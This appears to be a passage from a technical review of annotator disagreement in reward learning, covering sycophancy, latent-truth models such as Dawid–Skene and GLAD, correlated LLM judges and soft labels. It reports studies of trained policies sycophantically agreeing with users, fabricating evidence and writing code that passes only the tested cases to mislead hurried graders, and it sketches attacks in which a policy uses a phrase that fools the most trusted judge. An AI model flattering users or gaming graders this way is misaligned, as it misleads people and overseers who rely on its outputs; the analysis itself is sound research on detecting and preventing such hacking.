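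The other reason is the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when the reference model is equally likely to agree or disagree. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when that model is confident. This holds when training changes the model only slightly, but with a weak KL penalty, training can greatly change the behavior of even a confident model. If the reference model agrees only 2% of the time and replies that agree score 0.41 higher, training raises agreement to 3% with β = 1 but to 54% with β = 0.1. A model can also be confident about a question that divides people, so its uncertainty is a poor substitute for counting people's votes.

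Existing measurements fit the prediction only loosely. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model with users who took each side of a topic in turn. The model agreed with both cat lovers and dog lovers at least 95% of the time, but on the shape of the Earth it always agreed with one side and never with the other. On remote work, also a contested topic, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and with the other 10% of the time. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found no meaningful sycophancy on mathematical problems and suggests that sycophancy is strongest when questions are ambiguous and models are less confident.

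No published study seems to have measured how sycophancy varies with the split in human annotators' votes, before and after training. Researchers could test this using the items on which Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes each. They would add a user's opinion to each item, train a policy on human preferences, and check whether its agreement with the user rises most on the items with the closest votes.

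### Graders who lack time

Graders can also disagree because some of them make mistakes under time pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model affects the judgments of human graders with limited time. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program. Both tasks had reliable answer keys, which came from readers without a time limit for the passages and from a full set of tests for the programs.

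Wen and colleagues trained policies against cheaper stand-ins for human judgment. For the passages, they used either a reward model built for the task or a general one trained on users' votes between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training:

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
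|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were correct hardly more often than before. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators had time to try. The evaluators had not simply become careless, because they spent at least as long on these answers as on the earlier ones.

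Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users. The three found that the training code cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the policy could not have worked out the answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

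Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward model, but they supplied the full text, switched to a newer policy model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the policy could not learn the task, but the original model or prompt must also have contributed to the hacking.

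Wen and colleagues responded that they had deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. But they did not mention the shortened passages in their paper, and they presented the set-up as standard practice. Nobody has repeated the human evaluation or retrained the policies for the other two rows of the table. The study is still good evidence that people approved more wrong answers from these policies, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such policies.

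Even if the result holds, it concerns graders who lack time, not graders who truly disagree. More time would bring hurried graders closer to the answer key but would not settle a contested item. A policy can also mislead hurried graders without knowing anything about them, because a persuasive false quotation works on most people. The lie about a successful booking doesn't depend on knowing the user either, since no user could see the error. To satisfy graders who disagree, a policy must either know which one it faces or settle for pleasing the majority.

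Split votes look the same in both cases. In the programming task, different evaluators' judgments correlated at only 0.63, even though each program either passed the full tests or failed them. If the second round had no time limit, the repeat test described earlier could show how much of this disagreement came from rushing.

Wen and colleagues could detect hacking by comparing approval with a reliable answer key. Where no such key exists, researchers often use a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as catering to the training judge's preferences and looks for a gap between that judge's scores and those of a stronger one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the unanimous verdict of three other models as its reference.

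On a contested criterion, a gap between the training judge's score and that of a panel that must agree unanimously can appear without any hacking. Suppose 60% of careful judges, including the training judge, would accept a response. Three other judges, drawn independently, would all accept it only 22% of the time. A policy that learns to give such responses will widen the gap between the two scores, even though most careful judges would accept them.

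## Inferring a hidden true label from many annotators

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as an expert. A latent-truth model instead treats the right answer as hidden and estimates both it and each annotator's error rates from the votes alone. Developers can grade responses against the estimated answer, or use the estimated probability that a response is right as a reward. These models work well when annotators make independent mistakes about a fact. They can be badly overconfident when annotators hold different opinions, or when the annotators are language models that make the same mistakes.

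### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known model of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It estimates each clinician's error rates in compiling patient records without needing the true answers, which are often unavailable. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalyse their data, in which anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist graded every form three times, several weeks apart.

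The model assumes that each item i has one true class, which nobody observes. A share πₖ of all items belongs to class k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the true class is k.

A full matrix can describe habits that a single accuracy figure would hide. In another dataset that Pullin and colleagues analyse, five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth were decayed. Four of them were better at recognising healthy teeth than decayed ones. The fifth was better at recognising decayed teeth, and was the only one to report decay in 789 teeth.

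Once the true class is fixed, the model assumes that annotators answer independently of one another. The probability of the votes on item i is then

P(votes on i) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer, Σ adds over the classes and Π multiplies over the annotators.

Anyone who knew the true classes could count each annotator's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the likely classes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. The expectation step uses the current error rates to find qᵢ(k), the probability that item i belongs to class k given the votes:

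qᵢ(k) = πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / P(votes on i)

Statisticians call this the posterior probability. The maximisation step treats the posteriors as fractional counts and re-estimates the rates:

πₖ = average of qᵢ(k) over all items

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over items where j answered l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all items j labelled)

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", but Gao and Zhou (2016) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

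Suppose three annotators label ten items with two possible answers. The first two agree on all ten, and the third disagrees with them on four. A simple model gives each annotator a single accuracy and treats both answers as equally common. If EM starts from the vote shares, the majority's answer has a probability of 1 on the six unanimous items and 2/3 on the other four. The first two annotators then have an estimated accuracy of (6 + 4 × 2/3)/10 = 0.87, and the third has (6 + 4 × 1/3)/10 = 0.73.

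With those accuracies, the probability of the majority's answer on the four disputed items rises from 0.67 to 0.94. The next round moves the accuracies to 0.97 and 0.62, and further rounds move them towards 1 and 0.6. Nobody gave the algorithm a right answer, so it rates the third annotator as unreliable only because the other two agree with each other.

When annotators differ in accuracy, the model can assign a higher probability to the minority's answer. Suppose annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If A is true, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, because the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong. If B is true, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior probability of A is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

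Gao and Zhou prove that the true label can be inferred even when most annotators guess at random. In their example, a majority vote fails, while the error of the Dawid–Skene method falls exponentially as annotators are added. How fast it falls depends partly on a quantity in which an annotator of accuracy p counts for (2p − 1)², so one who is right 90% of the time counts as much as 16 who are right 60% of the time.

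Reversing every label and changing each annotator's accuracy from p to 1 − p fits the votes equally well, so the votes alone can't determine which set of labels is correct. Gao and Zhou choose between the two sets by assuming that annotators are right more than half the time on average. They also warn that the method is more sensitive to wrong assumptions than a majority vote is.

On the anaesthetists' data, the model assigned grades to 40 of the 45 patients with near certainty. Most of the errors it found were off by one grade. But two anaesthetists who draw the line between neighbouring grades in different places would produce the same pattern, and the model would count their difference as error.

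### Near-certainty from a divided vote

Suppose 100 annotators, each with an assumed accuracy of 0.7, split 60 to 40 between A and B. Forty votes on each side cancel out. Each of the remaining 20 votes for A multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so the odds in favour of A are

(0.7/0.3)²⁰ ≈ 23 million to one

The calculation compares only two explanations. Either A is true and 40 people made a mistake, or B is true and 60 people did. The model cannot represent 40 people with a different but defensible view, so it treats their disagreement as error.

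The vote is some evidence against the model's assumptions. If A were true and everyone were 70% accurate, 60 or fewer people would answer correctly only about 2% of the time. But the votes would be far less likely if B were true, so the model still assigns nearly all the probability to A.

Estimating the accuracy from the data helps only a little. If many items split this way, EM will estimate an accuracy of about 0.6, and the odds for A will be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one. Adding annotators increases the false confidence. With an accuracy of 0.7, a 3 to 2 vote gives A a posterior of 70% and a 12 to 8 vote gives it 97%, although 60% of people favour A in both cases.

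The model can also ignore a minority's votes on items that nobody disputes. Suppose the same 40 people dissent on half of all items, and all 100 agree on the rest. If EM starts from the majority labels and gives each person one accuracy, it will settle on 1 for the 60 and 0.5 for the 40, the accuracy of a coin toss. The votes of the 40 will then have no effect on any item, even though they answered carefully and consistently.

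*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a tutorial on these methods by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, acknowledges that medical diagnosis, sentiment and judgments of art do not always have a well-defined truth. Researchers have relaxed the model's assumptions in several ways, some of which allow more than one answer.

### Items of different difficulty

GLAD, a model for labelling images, lets items differ in difficulty as well as annotators in skill. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly as

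1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

where αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ, which is always positive, is the item's clarity. An annotator with an ability of zero guesses, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong answer. As an item's clarity approaches zero, everyone's accuracy on it approaches 50%, however able they are. EM estimates the abilities, the clarities and the true labels together.

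In one simulation, annotators of two skill levels labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online workers to identify Duchenne smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, in 160 photographs. GLAD agreed with trained experts on 78.12% of the photographs, compared with 71.88% for a majority vote.

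Both tests had a right answer for every image. On the 60/40 item, GLAD can attribute the disagreement to low item clarity instead of low annotator ability, so its ability estimates for the 40 dissenters need not fall as much. But it still assumes one answer is true. If all 100 annotators are equally able, the clarity value that best fits the vote makes each of them about 60% accurate, and the odds for A are again 3,300 to one. GLAD gives the two answers similar probabilities only when the vote is close to even, and a low clarity score does not distinguish a blurred photograph from a sharp one that people judged by different standards.

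### Groups with different answers

Votes on several items can show whether dissenters made mistakes or share an outlook, which a vote on one item cannot. Suppose 100 annotators label two items, and each item splits 60/40. If the dissenters made independent mistakes, about 16 annotators will dissent on both items. If they are a group with its own view, the same 40 will dissent on both.

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, look for such groups without assuming a single right answer. They cluster the answers to each task, then model the size of the cluster that annotator i falls into on task k as

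group size = λᵢ × μₖ + noise

where λᵢ is the annotator's reliability and μₖ is the task's clarity. In this model, reliable annotators usually end up in large groups, and a clear task produces a few large groups instead of many small ones.

They tested it on 402 online workers who each completed nine tasks, such as finding the pictures that contained sky, counting objects and choosing the most beautiful images. On the beauty tasks, almost every worker gave a different set of answers. One counting task showed 65 human-shaped drawings and asked how many humans there were. The largest group answered 65, but some workers answered zero, presumably because they didn't count drawings as humans.

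Both answers are reasonable readings of the question, so the item is ambiguous. Tian and Zhu's method shows that the second group exists, but it rates the workers who answered 65 as more reliable because there are more of them. The researchers' own answer key was also 65. If the same 100 people always split 60/40, the method would rate the larger group 1.5 times as reliable as the smaller one. This discounts the minority much less than giving it no weight would, but it still treats popularity as evidence of quality.

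The reliability scores helped where a correct count existed. The true counts for the four counting tasks were 65, 5, 8 and 27. Combining the answers of the ten highest-rated workers gave 65, 5, 8 and 26, while averaging all the workers' answers gave 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

Cultural consensus theory, which the psychologist William Batchelder and the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney helped develop, can infer a separate answer key for each group, but its basic version assumes one shared key. A respondent with competence D knows the key's answer to a question with probability D and otherwise guesses. On a question with two options, a respondent who guesses without bias therefore matches the key with probability D + (1 − D)/2.

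Two respondents with competences Dᵢ and Dⱼ will agree with probability (1 + DᵢDⱼ)/2. We can therefore calculate the product of their competences from how often they agree, even without knowing the answer key. For example, respondents with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should agree on 70% of questions. If some pairs agree much less often than their competences predict, they may be using different answer keys.

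Versions of the theory that allow several truths assign each respondent to a group and estimate an answer key for each group. For the 60/40 item, such a model can estimate A as the answer for one group and B for the other, instead of giving odds of 23 million to one for a single answer. But it can sort people into groups only if they have answered enough of the same questions, and crowd workers often label only a small part of a dataset.

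A shared mistake can also look like a shared point of view. Annotators who always choose the first option agree with one another, as do people with the same misconception. Tian and Zhu acknowledge that their method can fail if workers cheat together or a hard task misleads most of them in the same way. Someone has to look at the annotators' reasons to tell such a group from a real school of thought.

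### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a question has a correct answer that only a minority of annotators know. Dawid–Skene can still select that answer if those annotators' labels on other items indicate that they are reliable. In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that needs only one item. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

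Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. Suppose 65% of people say yes and predict, on average, that 75% will do so, while the other 35% say no and predict, on average, that 70% will say yes. The average prediction across everyone is then 73% for yes and 27% for no. The rule correctly chooses no because 35% of people said no, which is more than the predicted 27%.

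In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It works because informed people know something the others do not, and often also know what the others believe.

On a question of taste, neither side has that advantage. If 60% of people prefer A, the rule selects B when the average prediction of that share is 62%, and A when it is 58%. The outcome depends on how well people guess each other's tastes, so a policy trained on such keys would be rewarded for whichever taste people underestimate.

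### When the annotators are language models

Independence is a strong assumption even for human annotators. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call it debatable in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, but add that the Dawid–Skene model has proved very useful in practice. The assumption is harder to defend when the annotators are language models that may have learned from similar data.

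The estimate mentioned earlier, that nine such judges are worth about two independent votes, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of three datasets on which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 human votes per item. A judge made an error if it disagreed with the human majority. The effective number of votes from k judges is

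k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding any number of judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

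Dawid–Skene did not solve the problem. It was 70.7% accurate on the main dataset, slightly worse than a majority vote, and 89.5% accurate on another, where a majority vote was 88.7% accurate. It estimates each judge's accuracy only from agreement among the judges, so it overrates judges that make the same mistakes. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped either, because their errors were nearly as correlated as those of judges from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

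Contested items might explain some of the correlation, because a judge that sided with 40 of the 100 people was still counted as wrong. They don't explain all of it, since the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, which has a fixed answer for each pair of responses, they were equivalent to 1.99. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the figures may differ for current judges.

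Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The calculation draws each label from the item's overall vote split without tracking who gave it, so it cannot detect annotators who share a view across many items and may make human panels look more independent than they are.

### Posteriors as rewards

A developer could use a latent-truth model to combine several weak verifiers, rewarding each response with the posterior probability that it is right. In theory, this makes better use of the verifiers than a majority vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that estimates what the judges' errors have in common. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two short phrases that trick judges into approving bad answers. But they note that, in the work they surveyed up to September 2026, nobody had tested this method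 or those in Kohli's study inside reinforcement learning.

One study in the survey tested a simpler way to use an imperfect verifier in training. It chose the answer key by a vote among the policy's own answers and used a tool-based verifier to weight the votes. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier approved were correct, but weighted voting still outperformed ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the verifier rejected made results worse, which suggests that weak evidence can be useful as long as it isn't decisive on its own.

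Other studies in the survey correct the reward for a verifier's known error rates, which are a confusion matrix for right and wrong responses. One such correction replaces a reward r with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, an accepted response earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Right responses then earn 1 on average, and wrong ones 0. With real verifiers, corrections of this kind raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and by up to 6.7 in another. But when the answer keys were the model's own wrong answers, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment, a related correction failed even with the true error rates. The correction assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to earn a reward, but with such keys particular answers are more likely to earn one.

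GRPO cancels the correction if the developer applies it before calculating advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any fixed shift or scaling of the rewards. The same rescaling can hide a posterior's uncertainty. Suppose four of eight responses give an answer with a posterior of 0.8, and the other four give one with a posterior of 0.2. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the posteriors were 1 and 0. The policy can therefore still settle on one answer when the posterior is uncertain, unless the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation or limits the policy's change in some other way.

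A policy could also exploit the weights given to annotators. Suppose the three annotators from the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, judge whether responses are right, and right and wrong responses are equally common. Before training, a wrong response gets an average posterior probability of being right of 0.17, and a majority vote would accept it 21% of the time. If the policy finds a phrase that always persuades the best judge, the average posterior for a wrong response rises to 0.87, while a majority vote would accept it only 64% of the time. Because the posterior relies more on a single judge, it goes from being the better reward to the worse one once the policy finds the phrase.

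Re-estimating the judges' accuracies during training may not fix this. Suppose a phrase fools two of three judges, and the policy now uses it in 80% of its responses, all of them wrong. The third judge rejects these, and all three judges are right about the other 20%. If EM starts from the majority's verdicts, it will estimate the two fooled judges' accuracy at 100% and the third judge's at 20%. In the version with one accuracy per judge, a rejection by the third judge then multiplies the estimated odds that a response is right by four.

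GLAD also reverses the votes of annotators with negative ability, and Whitehill and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects against people who deliberately give wrong answers. A full confusion matrix is less extreme here. If half of the remaining 20% of responses are right, a rejection by the third judge lowers the odds by only about 11%, so the vote of the one judge who noticed the problem has little effect.

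No experiment described here tested these two attacks, but both follow from the models' formulas and from the finding that policies learn to produce phrases that a grader wrongly accepts. A developer could defend against them by including responses that people have checked and fixing those responses' labels in the model, as Whitehill and colleagues suggest for images with known answers. If enough of the checked responses contain the phrase, the judges it fools will lose their high ratings. This defence needs items with a known answer, so on contested items it can show which judges agree with the checkers, but not which judges are right.

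## Training on label distributions

A latent-truth model estimates a single right answer from a divided vote. A developer who thinks several answers may be right can instead train a model to predict how annotators split. The training target is then a soft label, which gives each answer a probability, usually the share of annotators who chose it. The soft label for the 60/40 item is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, whereas the majority label is 1 for A and 0 for B.

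Training on soft labels is supervised learning. The model assigns a probability to every answer, and the loss compares those probabilities with the vote shares. A policy in reinforcement learning gives one answer at a time and receives a reward for that answer alone, so the results below do not automatically apply to it.

### Why the best prediction equals the vote shares

Let qₖ be the share of annotators who chose answer k, and pₖ the probability the model gives that answer. With any number of answers, the cross-entropy loss given earlier for pairs of replies becomes

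L = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

It splits into two parts:

L = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ + Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)

The first part depends only on the votes, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the votes and the prediction. Because ln x is never larger than x − 1,

Σₖ qₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) ≤ Σₖ qₖ(pₖ/qₖ − 1) = Σₖ pₖ − Σₖ qₖ ≤ 0

The sums cover the answers that received votes, so the qₖ add up to 1 and the pₖ to at most 1. Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if pₖ = qₖ for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the vote shares.

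On the 60/40 item, with the soft label as the target, a model that gives A a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.85. With the majority label as the target, the losses are 0.51 and 0.01, so training rewards near-certainty. The soft label removes that incentive, but the model still learns any bias the annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers.

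### The case for keeping disagreement

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) rejects the idea that every item has a single correct label. It argues that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to agreement. It proposes "crowd truth", which collects many people's annotations of the same sentence and uses them to represent the range of reasonable readings. A developer can use soft labels without accepting this view of truth. They can believe that a majority may be wrong about a state capital and still keep the votes, because other items have more than one defensible answer.

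Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) tested whether disagreement has structure that reappears among new annotators, which it would not if it were only noise. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, fifty people used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Removing unreliable raters and unusable items left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

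They fitted two models to each pair's ratings. One was a single bell curve, which represents one answer with random scatter around it. The other could combine several bell curves. They then tested which model better predicted ten held-back ratings. For most pairs the choice of model made no difference, but where it did, the combination usually predicted better. Some disagreement therefore reappears among new raters, although a single value describes most pairs well enough. Lopsided scatter around one answer could also favour the combination, so extra curves do not always represent rival opinions.

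The linguist Barbara Plank took up the argument in 2022. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite Plank for the view that disagreement can reflect a diversity of views and often contains valuable information. The older practice of treating human disagreement as technical noise has lasted, however. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and criticise this practice as a "consensus trap".

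### Human labels for images

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) tested soft labels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. More than 2,500 people made 511,400 judgments on 10,000 images, about 51 per image. The researchers trained each of eight types of classifier on these images twice, once with the usual single labels and once with the vote shares.

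Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On a set of less similar images, in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The loss fell by much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second, because the classifiers became less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

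Soft labels helped more when each image had its own than when all images in a category shared one. For one classifier, the loss measured against people's votes was 0.54 after further training on single labels, 0.42 with the average soft label for each category, and 0.34 with a separate soft label for each image. Training on individual votes drawn at random from each image's vote shares gave 0.35, again about as good as training on the full shares.

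People disagreed about few of these images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1. Each image also has a correct label, and people disagreed mostly because the image was hard to make out. The experiment shows that vote shares can teach a model which mistakes are understandable, but it does not test cases where people hold different opinions.

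### A hundred votes per item

ChaosNLI, the 100-vote collection by Nie and colleagues, comes closer to contested items. It contains 464,500 votes on 4,645 items about what follows from a text or best explains an event. The 1,532 items about explanations, including the one about Sadie the hiker, are a complete test set and were not selected for close votes. On 10.6% of them, the majority of the 100 annotators disagreed with the stored key. Most of these items had either strong agreement or a clear split.

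Nie and colleagues could not use agreement to find careless annotators, because they wanted to measure disagreement. They mixed in items on which more than 95% of people had agreed, and blocked anyone who got too many of these wrong. The remaining annotators answered about 92% of the inference check items correctly, so even an item with one clear answer might receive seven or eight stray votes out of 100. The seven people who thought the woman with headphones was listening to music may have been careless, but carelessness at that rate cannot explain a 50 to 50 split.

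The researchers then asked a second group of 100 people to label some of the same items. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the two groups' vote shares differed by about 0.06 for one inference dataset and 0.07 for the other. The closest language models differed from the human shares by 0.22 and 0.31. On the second dataset, giving every answer the same probability came slightly closer to the human shares than any model did.

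These results are dated, since they come from models such as BERT and RoBERTa, released between 2018 and 2020. The models were trained on single labels. They were right about 90% of the time on the items with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least, so most of their errors were on items people disagreed on. Researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training language models on ambiguous labels.

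### How little five votes show

Most datasets have far fewer votes per item. With n independent votes, the standard error of a vote share q is

√(q(1 − q)/n)

For an item on which people split 60/40 in favor of answer A, the standard error of the observed vote share is 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. Five votes can also make different items look alike. A 4 to 1 vote for A occurs about 26% of the time on the 60/40 item and about 33% of the time on an item on which people split 90/10.

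The errors from having only a few votes per item partly cancel out in training if the model learns from many similar items and does not memorise each one. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect a few votes on many items than 100 votes on a few. Evaluation is harder, because a model that predicts the true shares exactly will still differ from the shares in five recorded votes.

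### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted human disagreement on four datasets. One task was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label for an item, and the other was to predict which labels particular annotators chose.

For the irony and inference datasets, the organisers scored the first task by Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the other two datasets, which used numerical scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the prediction into the actual shares. Lower scores are better on both measures, but scores from different datasets are not comparable. The baseline in the table predicts the most common training distribution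 for every item.

| Dataset | Annotators in total | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Similarity of two questions, −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference, three labels | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 |

The three best teams overall first predicted how each annotator would label an item and then combined the predictions into vote shares. The winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, it put as many of their earlier labels as possible into the prompt. These examples greatly improved its results, while information such as age and gender hardly helped. The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a much smaller model on text-annotator pairs and did best on the two datasets with only four annotators.

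*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which gave GPT-4o ten of each annotator's earlier labels. The tested models were good at copying personal habits, such as one annotator's frequent scores of 0, but they often predicted unanimity when an item looked straightforward. In one example, someone recalled the days of silver rupees, and another person replied "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators marked the reply as ironic, although the text gives no obvious sign of irony.

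The results may not carry over to new annotators, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. On irony, which had 506 annotators, the best system mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most frequent label. On inference, which had four annotators, the figures were 12.4% and 34.5%.

Chance also limits how good the irony scores can be, since each item has only about five votes. If every item split 60/40 and had five votes, a system that predicted the true shares would still score 0.33 on average. Manhattan distance can also favour overconfidence. On an item that splits 90/10, five votes are unanimous 59% of the time, so predicting 100% for the majority label scores 0.20 on average, better than the 0.24 for predicting the true shares. Cross-entropy, which the organisers had used in earlier years, does not favour overconfidence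 in this way, although they cite work showing that it behaves oddly in other ways. One team trained its system directly on Manhattan distance and tied for first place on irony.

### Reasoning models and disagreement

Models trained with verifiable rewards learn from tasks with one accepted answer, which might make them worse at anticipating disagreement among annotators. Ni and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it. They compared each with a model from the same family that had been trained on human feedback. Each model estimated what percentage of annotators would choose a given label, on data about hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

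On items where the minority held between a third and half of the votes, the models trained with verifiable rewards came closer to the human shares in 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Step-by-step reasoning helped the models trained on human feedback in 70% of comparisons on the divided items, so reasoning does not seem to be the problem. Making the models trained with verifiable rewards reason for longer did not reliably improve their results.

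In a small sample of cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart disagreed, R1 usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while its counterpart took their different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where answers are clear, encourages R1's approach.

The evidence for that cause is weaker than it looks from the 18% figure. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the models trained with verifiable rewards had smaller average errors on four of the five datasets than their counterparts did when answering without reasoning. They did worse on all five only when the counterparts also reasoned. The distilled models learned to imitate R1's output and did not go through its reinforcement learning. All these models are also much older than current ones.

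On the divided items, the language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17. But the researchers had selected these items for their close votes, often from a handful of annotators, so some of the splits were probably due to chance. On an item like the one about the woman with headphones, where a larger group overturned a narrow vote, a model could predict the population correctly and still score poorly.

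Ni and colleagues trained two much smaller models on thousands of vote shares, using squared error, which is also lowest on average when the prediction equals the vote share. These models beat the best large models on all the emotion data and some of the other data. Learning from real votes can therefore help more than using a larger model or longer reasoning.

The study also distinguishes predicting disagreement from calibration, the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. If A is marked correct on the 60/40 item, a model can be certain of A and have no calibration error, but its output won't show that 40% of people disagree.

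### Disagreement that depends on the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that people may disagree about an item in one format but not in another. For each of 720 prompts, the same two people judged two chatbot replies in both formats. In one, they rated each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other, they chose the better reply and said how much better it was.

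The annotators strongly disagreed on 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons, but mostly on different items. The overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give slightly more than 0.1. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators.

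Two annotators per item give an even noisier measure of disagreement than five, which lowers the overlap. But the same two people did both tasks, so a settled difference of opinion should often have appeared in both. A soft label therefore describes how particular people answered a particular question, and may be the wrong target if the model's task takes a different form.

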